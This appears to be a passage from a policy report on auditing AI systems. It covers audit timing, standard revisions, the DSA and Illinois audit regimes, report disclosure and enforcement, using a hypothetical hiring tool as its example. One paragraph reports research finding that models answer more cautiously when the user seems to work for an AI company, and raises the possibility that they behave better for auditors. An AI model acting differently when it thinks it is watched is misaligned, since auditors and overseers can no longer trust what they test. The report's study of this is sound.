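More frequent testing finds faults that earlier tests missed only if each test uses new pairs. If a fault appears in one of every 1,000 pairs, a single test of 300 random pairs misses it about three times in four, while four quarterly tests with fresh pairs would all miss it only 30 percent of the time. If the tester reuses the same 300 pairs, the later tests can catch faults that an update has introduced, but not an old fault that the first test missed. Reusing the pairs also gives the vendor a year to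 learn the questions.

Some models may behave differently depending on who is testing them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research, published in August 2026, in which the non-profit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. If a model also behaves better for auditors, testing it four times a year could give equally misleading results each time.

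### Audits triggered by change

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Roughly, this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or gives it a new purpose. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

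Certificates from notified bodies also expire. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*, a law firm's copy of the relevant article, gives a maximum of four years for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and five for AI in products covered by Annex I. A notified body can extend a certificate after a re-assessment. The hiring vendor assesses its own tool and has no such certificate, so an unchanged tool never comes up for renewal, although the vendor must keep monitoring it.

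A trigger works only if somebody notices the change and admits that it matters. The vendor may build its tool on another company's model, which that company could update without warning. Small updates can also add up to a large change without setting off a trigger. Suppose the tool's impact ratio starts at 0.88 and each of twelve monthly updates lowers it by 0.01. No single update looks substantial, but after a year the ratio is 0.76 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. The vendor should compare each new version with the last one the auditor tested, rather than with last month's.

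Triggers can also discourage improvements. A vendor that discovers its tool marks down applicants for career breaks might delay fixing it if any change to the scoring required paying for a full audit. AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment when a company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. Besides a new model, its triggers include changes to data, permissions and human oversight, a new customer population, a serious incident and a newly discovered capability.

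### Continuous monitoring

Continuous monitoring avoids the wait between audits. For the hiring tool, a program could calculate the impact ratio every week from real applications and alert an auditor when it falls. This would catch a gradual decline and cost little once the vendor agreed to share the data. But for a frontier developer, Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with constant monitoring would cost several million dollars a year.

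A weekly ratio would not reveal the blind applicants whose forms time out. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, made a related objection to Krywko, that sampling a model's everyday conversations doesn't help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors who monitor a company from its own offices may also grow too close to the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

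The hiring vendor would do best to combine several of these rules. It could monitor the ratio weekly, have an outsider retest the scores after every change of model, and pay for a yearly audit of its records and staff. The yearly audit could also catch changes that nobody had reported.

### What a doubling time of 3.6 months means

The strongest argument for shorter intervals is the speed of AI progress. METR measures the "time horizon" of AI models, meaning the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks. A year contains 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.33 doublings, and

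2^3.33 ≈ 10

The length of task that the best models can handle grows about 1.8-fold between quarterly tests and about tenfold between yearly audits. If the trend lasted, that length would double ten times over a three-year certificate, an increase of about 1,000-fold.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. That would put the yearly increase between about eightfold and thirteenfold. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers,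 and may not extend to other work.

An auditor can't use this figure to calculate when a finding about names or explanations will lapse, because it measures capability rather than ethical risk. A model that can finish tasks ten times as long is not ten times as biased, and may well be fairer. The figure also describes the best models available, whereas the hiring tool may run on the same model for two years.

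A finding that a model can't do something can become false even if nobody changes the model, so auditors should recheck such findings more often than findings about fairness. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that only produced text. People assumed that these models couldn't carry out projects with many steps until early 2023, when a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model together and had them pursue a plan. Similarly, a model that poses no risk of helping bioterrorists today may pose one later, when better tools for designing biological molecules exist.

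### How auditors follow a standard through its versions

A contract may require an audit against "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" or just "ISO/IEC 42001". By convention, a dated reference means that edition only, and an undated one means the latest edition. With a dated reference, the vendor knows exactly what it has to do, but the edition goes out of date. An undated reference avoids this problem but lets a standards committee change the contract's requirements without asking either party.

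When a new edition of a standard appears, certified companies get a transition period to move to it. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to set these periods for most management systems. It closed on 1 January 2026, and a notice on its archived news page directs readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (IAF, 2024). Under the IAF's procedure, accreditation bodies had to apply the transition rules before accrediting a certifier for the new edition, and certifiers had to apply them before certifying a client (IAF, 2023). The rules for certifiers, set out in ISO/IEC 17021-1, change too. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *New Standard Raises the Bar on Management System Certification* records a two-year transition after the 2015 revision.

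The 2015 revision of ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, shows the usual sequence. IAF published its *Transition Planning Guidance for ISO 9001:2015* in June 2015, three months before the new edition was due. Companies then had three years to move to the new edition. According to IAF's *Important information for Certification Bodies*, every audit, including surveillance audits, had to use the new edition from 15 March 2018, which left about six months to deal with failures. IAS, an American accreditation body, states in its *Policy for Transition to ISO 9001 2015 ISO 14001 2015* (2017) that certifiers could no longer issue accredited certificates to the old edition once the period ended.

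While companies were moving to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, two companies with valid certificates may have met different requirements. SecAware's blog post *Transition to ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) notes that companies had about three years to move, and that surveillance audits during that time could use whichever edition the company preferred. The extra work was modest. BM Certification, a certifying company, offers to check the changes during a regular audit or in a separate one, and adds at least half an auditor's working day. An audit against a revision that required new tests of an AI system would take much longer.

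A gap audit examines only the differences between the old and new texts of a standard. It depends on a table that maps each old clause to its replacement, and AIUC-1 keeps retired clauses in its list for this purpose. Clause E007, on documenting the approval of system changes, is now marked "retired", with a note that it has merged with E004. The mapping alone doesn't prove that the old evidence is enough, because the current E004 also requires the company to name a person accountable for each approval. An auditor who had found good approval records under E007 could reuse that finding, but would still have to check that each approval has a named accountable person.

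An audit report needs to name the version of the standard it used. AIUC-1, for example, changes several times a year, so "AIUC-1 certified" means little without the release date. AIUC recommends that every assessment record give the version of the criteria, the system's configuration, the date and scope of the tests, and the events that will require a new assessment. The record should also state the system's status, such as approved, suspended or due for reassessment.

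### A timeline for the hiring tool

Suppose an auditor checks a hiring tool in March 2027 against a hypothetical standard for fair recruitment, and a certifier issues a certificate valid for three years. In January 2028 the standards body publishes a revised edition with a two-year transition period. In June 2028 the vendor replaces the tool's model.

| Finding in March 2027 | After the standard's revision | After the change of model |
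|---|---|---|
| Names: no difference in 300 pairs | Survives, since only the clause number has changed | Lapses |
| Impact ratio: 0.83, a pass at 0.80 | The measurement survives, but the new threshold is 0.85, so the tool now fails | Lapses |
| Explanations: all 50 rejected applicants in the sample received one | The auditor must reread the 50 replies, which now have to give the main reason | Applicants still get replies, but the reasons need checking again |
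| Updates: the vendor tested for bias before all five updates in the sample | Survives | Survives as evidence of past practice, with a sixth update to check |
| Career breaks: no criterion, so no test | Needs a first test | Needs a test on the new model |

The revision doesn't affect how the tool behaves, so the auditor can often apply the new text to the old evidence. The auditor can see that 0.83 is below 0.85 without running the tool again. The replies to applicants are useful only if the auditor kept them, which is a good reason to store the evidence for as long as the certificate lasts. The change of model, by contrast, invalidates the test results, but much of what the auditor learned about the vendor's management still holds.

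In March 2028 the certifier carries out its first surveillance audit, sampling complaints and update records. The vendor chooses to be audited against the old edition, which is allowed during the transition. The tool passes, although its impact ratio is too low under the new edition. If the certifier audits only on schedule, its next visit is in March 2029. For nine months the vendor would be advertising a certificate for a changed model that no outsider had tested. Requiring a retest whenever the model changes would close this gap.

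The vendor should also tell the auditor about planned updates. A career-break test run in May 2028 would be out of date within weeks, so it would be cheaper to wait for the new model and move to the new edition at the same time. The supermarket may keep running the old model until September. Until then, the March 2027 test results still apply to its applicants, rather than the results for the new model.

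### Whether an audit should always use the newest standard

Requiring auditors to always use the newest standard would avoid the odd result in March 2028. There is a good case for this rule, since standards committees learn from earlier mistakes and customers usually want to know whether a product meets today's expectations. A vendor that can choose an older edition will also tend to choose whichever one it passes. Manheim and colleagues argue that a safety standard suited to ChatGPT at its release would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023.

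The rule depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false: that the newest standard is better than the last, that it already applies to the auditee, and that there is only one newest standard.

A legislature or committee may weaken a standard because of lobbying, cost or a change of government. If the EEOC withdraws its guidelines, a tool with an impact ratio of 0.50 will no longer fall below a federal threshold. The Justice Department objects on legal grounds, so an auditor could reasonably keep the 1978 threshold in a voluntary ethics audit, provided they state in the report its date and that the government has withdrawn it. But auditors shouldn't automatically pick the strictest edition, since a stricter rule on selection rates can conflict with equal opportunity.

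If auditors test the hiring tool against the EU's high-risk requirements while those are postponed, their report has to distinguish failing a requirement from breaking the law, because a careless reader could assume that a tool that fails is illegal.

When countries disagree, the auditor has to ask where people use the system and which standard the company has promised to follow there, not which text is newest. China's rules for chatbots are newer than UNESCO's Recommendation, but that gives them no authority over a chatbot's answers to a user in Berlin.

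A more defensible rule would be to use the newest edition that applies to the auditee, choose it before seeing any results, and explain any exception. The vendor in the timeline could then still use the old edition in March 2028, but the auditor would have to report that a newer one existed.

### Reporting against both versions

The auditor could also report against both editions of the standard. Suppose the new model's impact ratio is 0.84 and the old one's was 0.83. A report that used only the edition in force at each date would show a pass in 2027 and a fail in 2028, and a reader might conclude that the tool had become less fair. Reporting against both editions shows that the tool improved slightly but the threshold rose by more. This takes almost no extra work when the two editions use the same measurement. It also prevents a vendor from presenting a lower pass mark as progress if the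 standard is weakened.

Reporting against both old and new editions of a standard becomes expensive when the editions need different tests, and confusing when there are many of them. A vendor that sells in three countries, each with an old and a new edition, could end up with six verdicts and advertise the best one. Reporting against an old edition is also pointless if its method proves unsound. Manheim and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models, where OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers. If the hiring vendor had seen an old edition's test applications in advance, passing would be worthless under any edition.

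Reporting results against both the old and new editions of a standard makes most sense during a transition period and after a revision that weakens the standard. The auditor should name one edition beforehand as the basis for the overall opinion and give the result under the other as a comparison.

### The case for an AI Audit Standards Board

Someone has to write new editions of the audit standards, and existing committees are slow. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to develop and update the rules for audits. They compare it to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules and gives guidance when new questions come up.

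The 2025 version of *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* argues that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Models gain abilities that nobody predicted, people find new uses for them, and the technology around them changes. Meanwhile, governments, companies and academics keep publishing overlapping proposals, and no group has the authority to declare any of them obsolete. The 2024 version (Manheim, Martin and colleagues) claimed that creating auditing standards was "actively harmful" because it added to this confusion. The 2025 version says only that current approaches can be. This weaker claim is easier to believe, since a vendor with an imperfect standard at least has something to test against.

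The board would rely on general principles, supported by rules that it could change quickly. Manheim and colleagues worry that fixed numerical limits become targets. If reducing bias costs money, a company will tend to stop just below the limit. The board might instead require companies to disclose how they tested for bias and let them adopt better methods as these appear. It could also write separate protocols for a model, the company's management and a particular use such as medicine. If hiring tools began to interview applicants by voice, for example, the board could issue guidance on testing how they treat accents without waiting to revise the whole standard.

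Principles allow this flexibility, but they are harder to check than rules. An auditor can say whether a ratio is above 0.80, but a requirement for "appropriate testing for bias" reintroduces the vagueness that criteria are meant to remove. Manheim and colleagues accept that some rules and minimum standards will be necessary.

#### Capture

AI companies know most about their own models and can pay people to attend every meeting, so they could dominate the board. Manheim and colleagues admit that a board would not by itself solve the problem of capture, but they want industry to take an active part because companies are more likely to follow rules they helped write.

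The US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a model for independent AI audits, proposed in 1993 that companies count employee stock options as an expense. Companies objected, the Senate passed a resolution against the plan, and the board retreated. It did not make the change compulsory until 2004. Although the board was independent of government, companies could still use their political influence to put pressure on it.

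Some protections are fairly obvious, such as charging a compulsory levy instead of taking donations, limiting industry seats and publishing every member's vote. The paper leaves funding and governance to a future coalition, so it is hard to say how well this board would resist pressure. But capture also happens without a board, since companies already help to write the standards and pay the auditors, often with less publicity than a board would attract.

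#### Speed

The stock-options case also gives reason to doubt that a board can revise its standards quickly. A board that consults widely may need a year for each revision, and in that time the length of the tasks frontier models can handle grows about tenfold. If the board consults less, it loses part of what was meant to make it trustworthy.

Changing the rules too often also causes problems. Every revision requires new mapping tables, gap audits and training, and a small vendor might spend more on following the standard than on making its tool fairer. Manheim and colleagues recognise that rule changes can easily produce conflicting rules.

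The board can reduce the difficulty by treating methods and values differently. Testers need to replace a test at once if it has leaked into a model's training data, and they can do this without consulting the public. The question of how much inequality between men and women is acceptable doesn't change every 3.6 months, so there is time to ask people about it.

#### Legitimacy

That question is also the one a board of experts has the weakest claim to decide. Manheim and colleagues write that an audit should establish facts, and that regulators and lawmakers should decide what to require. But later in the paper, they want standards-setting groups to define tests that a model must pass, and to halt its development or release if it fails. A body with that power would in effect be making law.

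They are right that people harmed by algorithms rarely help write standards, and they call for such people to be represented. But they describe a coalition of AI companies, auditors, regulators, government bodies and international agencies to set up the board, and they don't mention job applicants or anyone who speaks for them. An international board would also have to deal with governments that disagree about what a chatbot may say, and expertise in auditing wouldn't help settle that.

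A public agency could do some of the same work with a clearer mandate. California's agency, for instance, already has a duty to revise its criteria for designating auditors, and voters can hold the state government responsible for the results. But an agency is limited to one jurisdiction and may struggle to recruit people who understand the newest models.

The proposal looks strongest for a board with a limited role. The board could maintain test methods, retire those that no longer work, publish mapping tables and set transition periods, while legislatures keep control of the thresholds. Lawmakers who adopt its texts could use dated references, so that a new edition would bind only after they approved it. Changes that involve questions of value would take longer, but a change to the test applications for a hiring tool could still take effect the same week.

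## What a report must say and who may read it

Most people who rely on an audit can't repeat it. A supermarket manager deciding whether to buy the hiring tool has only the auditor's report, or perhaps only the vendor's description of it. Schiff and colleagues found that ethics audits tended to lack robust reporting to outsiders.

### What a reader needs

A usable report on the hiring tool would contain at least these items.

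| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The version on sale in March 2027, with the supermarket's settings |
| Exclusions | Video interviews, applicants' age, and what recruiters did with the ranking |
| Standard | The title and edition, and whether a newer edition exists |
| Access received | Outputs and update records, but no training data |
| Methods | 300 pairs of applications that differed only in the name, and 50 replies to rejected applicants, 20 of whom had applied before the vendor introduced explanations |
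| Conflicts of interest | The vendor paid a fixed fee in advance and bought nothing else from the auditor |
| Findings | Names: met. Explanations: not met, because 14 of the 30 later applicants received only a standard sentence |
| Auditee's response | The vendor accepts the finding on explanations and promises a fix by June |
| Limits of the opinion | The test on names would probably miss a fault affecting one application in 1,000 |

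The vendor has the most to gain from not mentioning what an audit excluded, as HireVue's publicity in 2021 shows. The company, which sells software for assessing job interviews, had hired ORCAA, the consultancy of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its product. In January HireVue announced the results, along with its decision to stop analysing applicants' faces, and quoted the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

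Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and objected in *Fast Company* that it didn't support such a broad claim. ORCAA had examined one use, the assessment of people early in their careers, and not the facial analysis or the predictions of job performance that critics had attacked. HireVue also controlled access to the report, so people who saw the announcement couldn't easily compare the two.

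The quoted conclusion may well have been true of the assessments ORCAA examined, but the sentence doesn't identify them. An auditor can make such selective quotation harder by writing a short summary that lists what the audit excluded and letting the vendor quote it only in full.

### Pass marks, grades and written reviews

A pass-or-fail opinion suits a buyer who has to decide, or a law that attaches consequences to failure. But it hides how close the result was. With a threshold of 0.80, tools with impact ratios of 0.50 and 0.79 both fail, while one with 0.81 passes. It also gives a vendor just below the threshold a strong reason to argue about every borderline case.

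Grades preserve more of this information. The four-grade scale that Kim and colleagues tested can distinguish a mediocre system from a terrible one. However, excellent paperwork can make up for biased scores in an overall grade, and readers may not know what the second-best grade requires.

In a narrative review, the auditor explains the evidence and reasoning without fitting them to a scale. This works well for an unprecedented event, such as the attack on Hugging Face, for which nobody had criteria ready. It is less useful to an employer comparing vendors, and the audited company can quote only the most favorable sentence.

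For the hiring tool, the best report would probably give a verdict and a figure for each criterion, followed by a written opinion that can't overturn a failure. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor can give what accountants call a disclaimer of opinion, which is neither a pass nor a fail. This can help an auditee that would otherwise have failed.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

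Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, show how these choices work in practice. The law requires audits of platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover the platforms' recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts and videos people see, though they are not about AI in general.

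Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces Article 37, which requires each company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets the DSA's obligations, such as protecting children and assessing the risks its service creates for society. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous twelve months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

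The audit report must include the methods, the main findings, a declaration of interests and a list of the outsiders the auditor consulted. An auditor who couldn't examine something must explain why. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds that the report must include the contract between the auditor and the company as an annex.

The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation, and an overall opinion on the same scale. A single negative opinion on an obligation makes the overall opinion negative. Each opinion requires "reasonable" assurance, which the European Commission defines as high but not absolute.

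Under the Commission's rules, the comments in a "positive with comments" verdict should not concern compliance itself, although the name suggests a middle grade. An auditor may give this verdict when a company meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about the benchmark. A platform could therefore set an easy benchmark, meet it and still receive a positive verdict. A reader who only counted positive verdicts would miss the auditor's doubts about the benchmark.

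If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt an implementation report. It can refuse a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

The company must publish both reports and its own risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit report, as Prighter also notes. It may remove confidential information or details that would endanger security, but it must then send regulators the complete version and justify the removals.

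The audit system will soon cover a general-purpose chatbot. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and its additional duties start at the end of December (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Under the Commission's timetable, the auditor has until about the end of 2027 to complete the first report, so the public may not see it until March 2028.

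### What the published rounds found

In the first round, published in late 2024, 18 of 19 services received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG, an accounting firm that carries out some of these audits. The professional magazine Compact reports that Wikipedia was the exception. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received negative opinions.

These overall results show little about how the services differ, because a service with one failure gets the same result as a service with twenty. The findings on individual obligations look much better. KPMG (2026) counts 72 percent of them as positive in the first round, 17 percent as positive with comments and 11 percent as negative. In the second round, the shares were 79, 15 and 6 percent.

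Some of what KPMG calls a steady improvement may come from auditors withholding their judgement. The three shares add up to 100 percent in both years, so they apparently leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. If an auditor replaces a negative finding with a disclaimer, the share of negative findings falls even though the platform has changed nothing.

Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), was the only auditor to give negative findings on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. X had told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed, but failed to produce it. X also limited the reach of borderline posts instead of removing them, and it had treated this only as a safeguard, without considering whether the policy itself created risks.

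X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because the Commission was already investigating the same matters and might reach a different view. For the second round X hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on obligations under investigation. BDO was following the guidance of an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. Albert is right to find the timing of the change conspicuous, since X could expect BDO to withhold opinions of the kind FTI had given. Changing auditors is legal, though, and some audit regimes require it to protect independence.

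*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok. The auditors argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they hadn't seen. That is a reason for caution, but somebody else may always know more, so the same argument would excuse almost any auditor from judging anything. An auditor could instead give a finding "on the evidence we examined" and mention the Commission's investigation. FTI's audit shows that this is possible.

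Holznagel also found that auditors avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out legal interpretation, so EY mostly copied the legal text as its criteria and added the company's own definitions. For example, Facebook defined users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content as those with at least seven violations in a year. Holznagel would rather have auditors publish their own interpretation of such words, even if auditors then disagree. Accountants can't settle what a law means, but they have to apply some interpretation of it, and the report should tell readers whose interpretation they applied.

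The weakest results concern recommender systems. In its YouTube audit, EY checked that the main factors in the system's code and documentation matched what the company had told the public, but it gave no opinion or assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. One reason it gave was that algorithms may not consistently work as intended, but that is a better reason to test them than to exclude them. Holznagel read most, but not all, of the first-round reports and took many examples from EY. Still, KPMG and Deloitte used similar disclaimers, and the three firms carried out 17 of the 19 audits.

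The third round of reports is still coming out. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. This suggests that auditors and companies do better when someone else has spelled out what a vague duty requires. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Readers can at least see the company's argument and the auditor's answer.

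The scope of the audits is also growing. Compact notes that the third round adds commitments under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation. A service could therefore receive more negative findings than last year without having become worse.

### The Illinois Act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require independent audits of frontier developers, but it gives regulators less than the DSA does. It applies to developers of the largest models if they and their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a developer must hire a third party to audit it every year.

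The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to release information about new models. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section, so the compulsory audit doesn't cover it.

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
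- any material deviations, with an explanation, the developer's rationale and recommendations where they apply
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts
- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

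This covers most of what a reader needs. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to list exclusions or state how much confidence the work supports. It also refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so the auditor ought to name the standard and edition used.

The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding a year later.

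The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a short overview of the findings and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

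State officials can request the report, but the Illinois General Assembly specified access "with redactions". The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. But the Act exempts any unredacted copy in officials' possession from public-records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to have one sometimes. The attorney general might obtain an unredacted copy in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and those grounds could be in the redacted passages.

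The risk of leaks is a weak reason for this arrangement. Developers must already send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and officials must limit access to people who need to know. If the state can protect those summaries, it can probably protect an audit report too.

The developer publishes the summary and decides on the redactions, so publicity like HireVue's is a risk here too. The Act offers some protection by forbidding large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

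### Publication and confidentiality

Companies have three main reasons to keep audit reports confidential: trade secrets, security and candour. Trade secrets justify removing some details but rarely a whole finding. The hiring vendor can publish its tool's impact ratio without revealing the formula behind the scores. Competitors might learn that the tool performs badly, but poor performance isn't a trade secret that deserves to be kept from customers.

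Security is a better reason to withhold details, especially for frontier models. An auditor who discovers how to make a model help with a biological weapon shouldn't publish the instructions, but can usually report that the safeguard failed. Many security problems are temporary. If applicants can trick the hiring tool with hidden text, the auditor could withhold the method for 30 days while the vendor fixes the problem, much as Wilson's team agreed to do for Pymetrics.

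The argument from candour is that people speak and write less openly when they expect outsiders to read the result. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications out of court. A company that follows such advice too eagerly may put less in writing, leaving the auditor less to examine.

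A vendor that must publish every failure may decide not to hire an auditor, which is a serious problem for voluntary audits. It matters less when the law requires the audit and gives the auditor access. The need for candour is a better reason to keep interview notes and the names of junior staff confidential than to keep the auditor's opinion confidential. Regulators are supposed to find governance failures, and audit reports are meant to help them.

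Publication also lets outsiders check the auditor. Holznagel could criticise EY's approach to legal interpretation because the contract was public. Barenstein could find the error in ProPublica's COMPAS figures because the journalists had released their data. In both cases the auditor had little reason to look for the weakness.

But hundreds of published pages may go unread. Scott and Jahangir describe the DSA documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library that people can question through an AI assistant and that links to the original pages. The search matches exact words, so it can miss relevant passages that use different terms. Errors in the extracted text can also affect tables and footnotes.

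### Reports in layers

An auditor can serve different readers with different versions. Accountants already do this with their security examinations, where a detailed SOC 2 report goes to a restricted audience and a shorter SOC 3 report can go to anyone. For the hiring tool, the versions might be:

| Version | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | Applicants, small employers and journalists | The version tested, the opinion, every failed criterion and the exclusions |
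| Public report | Researchers and campaign groups | Methods, figures, the contract, the vendor's response and marked redactions |
| Restricted report | Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement | Advice on settings, and weaknesses the vendor hasn't yet fixed |
| Full report | The regulator | Everything, including the redacted passages |

The summary could give a rosier picture than the full report. The auditor should therefore write every version, and a criterion reported as failed in one must be reported as failed in all of them. Another reason to give the regulator the full report is that it can then compare the versions.

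In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests a good test for redactions, though it applies the test to developers' own risk reports rather than to audits. Someone who reads only the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a conclusion about the overall level of risk similar to that of someone with all the developer's information. If removing a passage would change a reader's mind about whether to buy the hiring tool, the vendor should leave it in or publish a usable substitute.

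### Freedom to disagree in public

Under Anthropic's framework, the law would also require frontier developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review of whether the report contained enough information, how rigorous the analysis was, and whether the redactions were appropriate and important. It would also state whether it disagreed with any key claim, especially about the overall level of risk.

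The evaluator couldn't disclose confidential information, such as a model's size or design, but could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. This goes further than the Illinois Act, which doesn't require the auditor to comment on the redactions and lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements.

Anthropic would be subject to these rules itself, so it has an interest in how demanding they are. Even so, under the proposal companies would give up the final say on their own safety claims, which they usually want to keep. The proposal covers only catastrophic risks, but the idea would work for hiring tools too. The vendor could publish its claim that the tool is fair, and the auditor could publish a review of that claim, without either having to approve the other's text.

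The framework doesn't specify who decides whether a disputed fact is confidential. A developer could object to one sentence after another until little of the criticism was left. A regulator with the full report could settle such disputes, and the evaluator could at least disclose how many passages it had removed at the developer's request.

Evaluators may also hesitate to use a right to publish. The METR investigators, for example, worried about future invitations. Anthropic acknowledges a related danger, that developers will look for the most generous evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated evaluators could be assigned to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Publishing a well-argued disagreement might then bring an evaluator more work.

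## What happens after a bad finding

An auditor who finds that a supermarket's hiring tool marks women down usually can't make the vendor fix it or stop the supermarket from using it. The audit only produces information, and somebody with power over either company has to act on it.

| Route | Who can start it | Where it tends to break down |
|---|---|---|
| Correction plan with a re-check | The auditee, or an auditor, customer or regulator who insists on one | Nobody comes back to check |
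| Suspension or loss of a certificate | The certifier | The certifier loses a paying client, and customers may not notice |
| Exclusion from a market | A regulator with legal power over the product | The law may exempt the product or not yet apply |
| Exclusion from public contracts | The public body that is buying | Officials never see the finding, or can't do without the product |
| Fine | A regulator, sometimes through a court | The regulator doesn't look, or paying costs less than complying |
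| Lawsuit | People who were harmed, and some public authorities | People don't know that a tool harmed them |
| Publicity | Anyone who has the finding | Attention fades, or the company fixes only what the auditor tested |

### Corrections, certificates and contracts

If the vendor promises in April to retrain the tool by June, someone independent should then test the retrained version with new applications, since the vendor has already seen the old ones. This step is easy to skip or put off. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, recommended changes to how New York City's government uses AI. Three years later the city had carried out only part of the advice, as McDonough (2026) reports in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. The city had defined AI and set up a steering committee. But according to Route Fifty's article of the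 same title (2026), some risk assessments were still voluntary, and the city still relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The Comptroller can publish such results but can't order the city to act on them.

A certifier has more leverage. Under the general rules for certifying bodies, it must suspend a certificate if the vendor's management system seriously or persistently fails the requirements. If the vendor doesn't fix the problem, usually within six months, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The vendor can still sell the tool, so these measures hurt it only if customers insist on a certificate and check that it is still valid.

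Under the EU AI Act, a national authority that finds a high-risk system in breach can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority. The authority's power will matter little for the hiring tool before December 2027, when the high-risk requirements start to apply. Public buyers can act sooner. EU procurement law lets them exclude a supplier whose serious failures ended an earlier contract, although the supplier can become eligible again by showing that it has put things right. A city that pays out benefits through one company's software may hesitate to exclude that company because it has no replacement for the software.

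### Fines and lawsuits

Regulators sometimes start investigating before they have an audit, even where the law requires one. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly over its misleading blue verification badges. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, before any auditor had reported under the Act.

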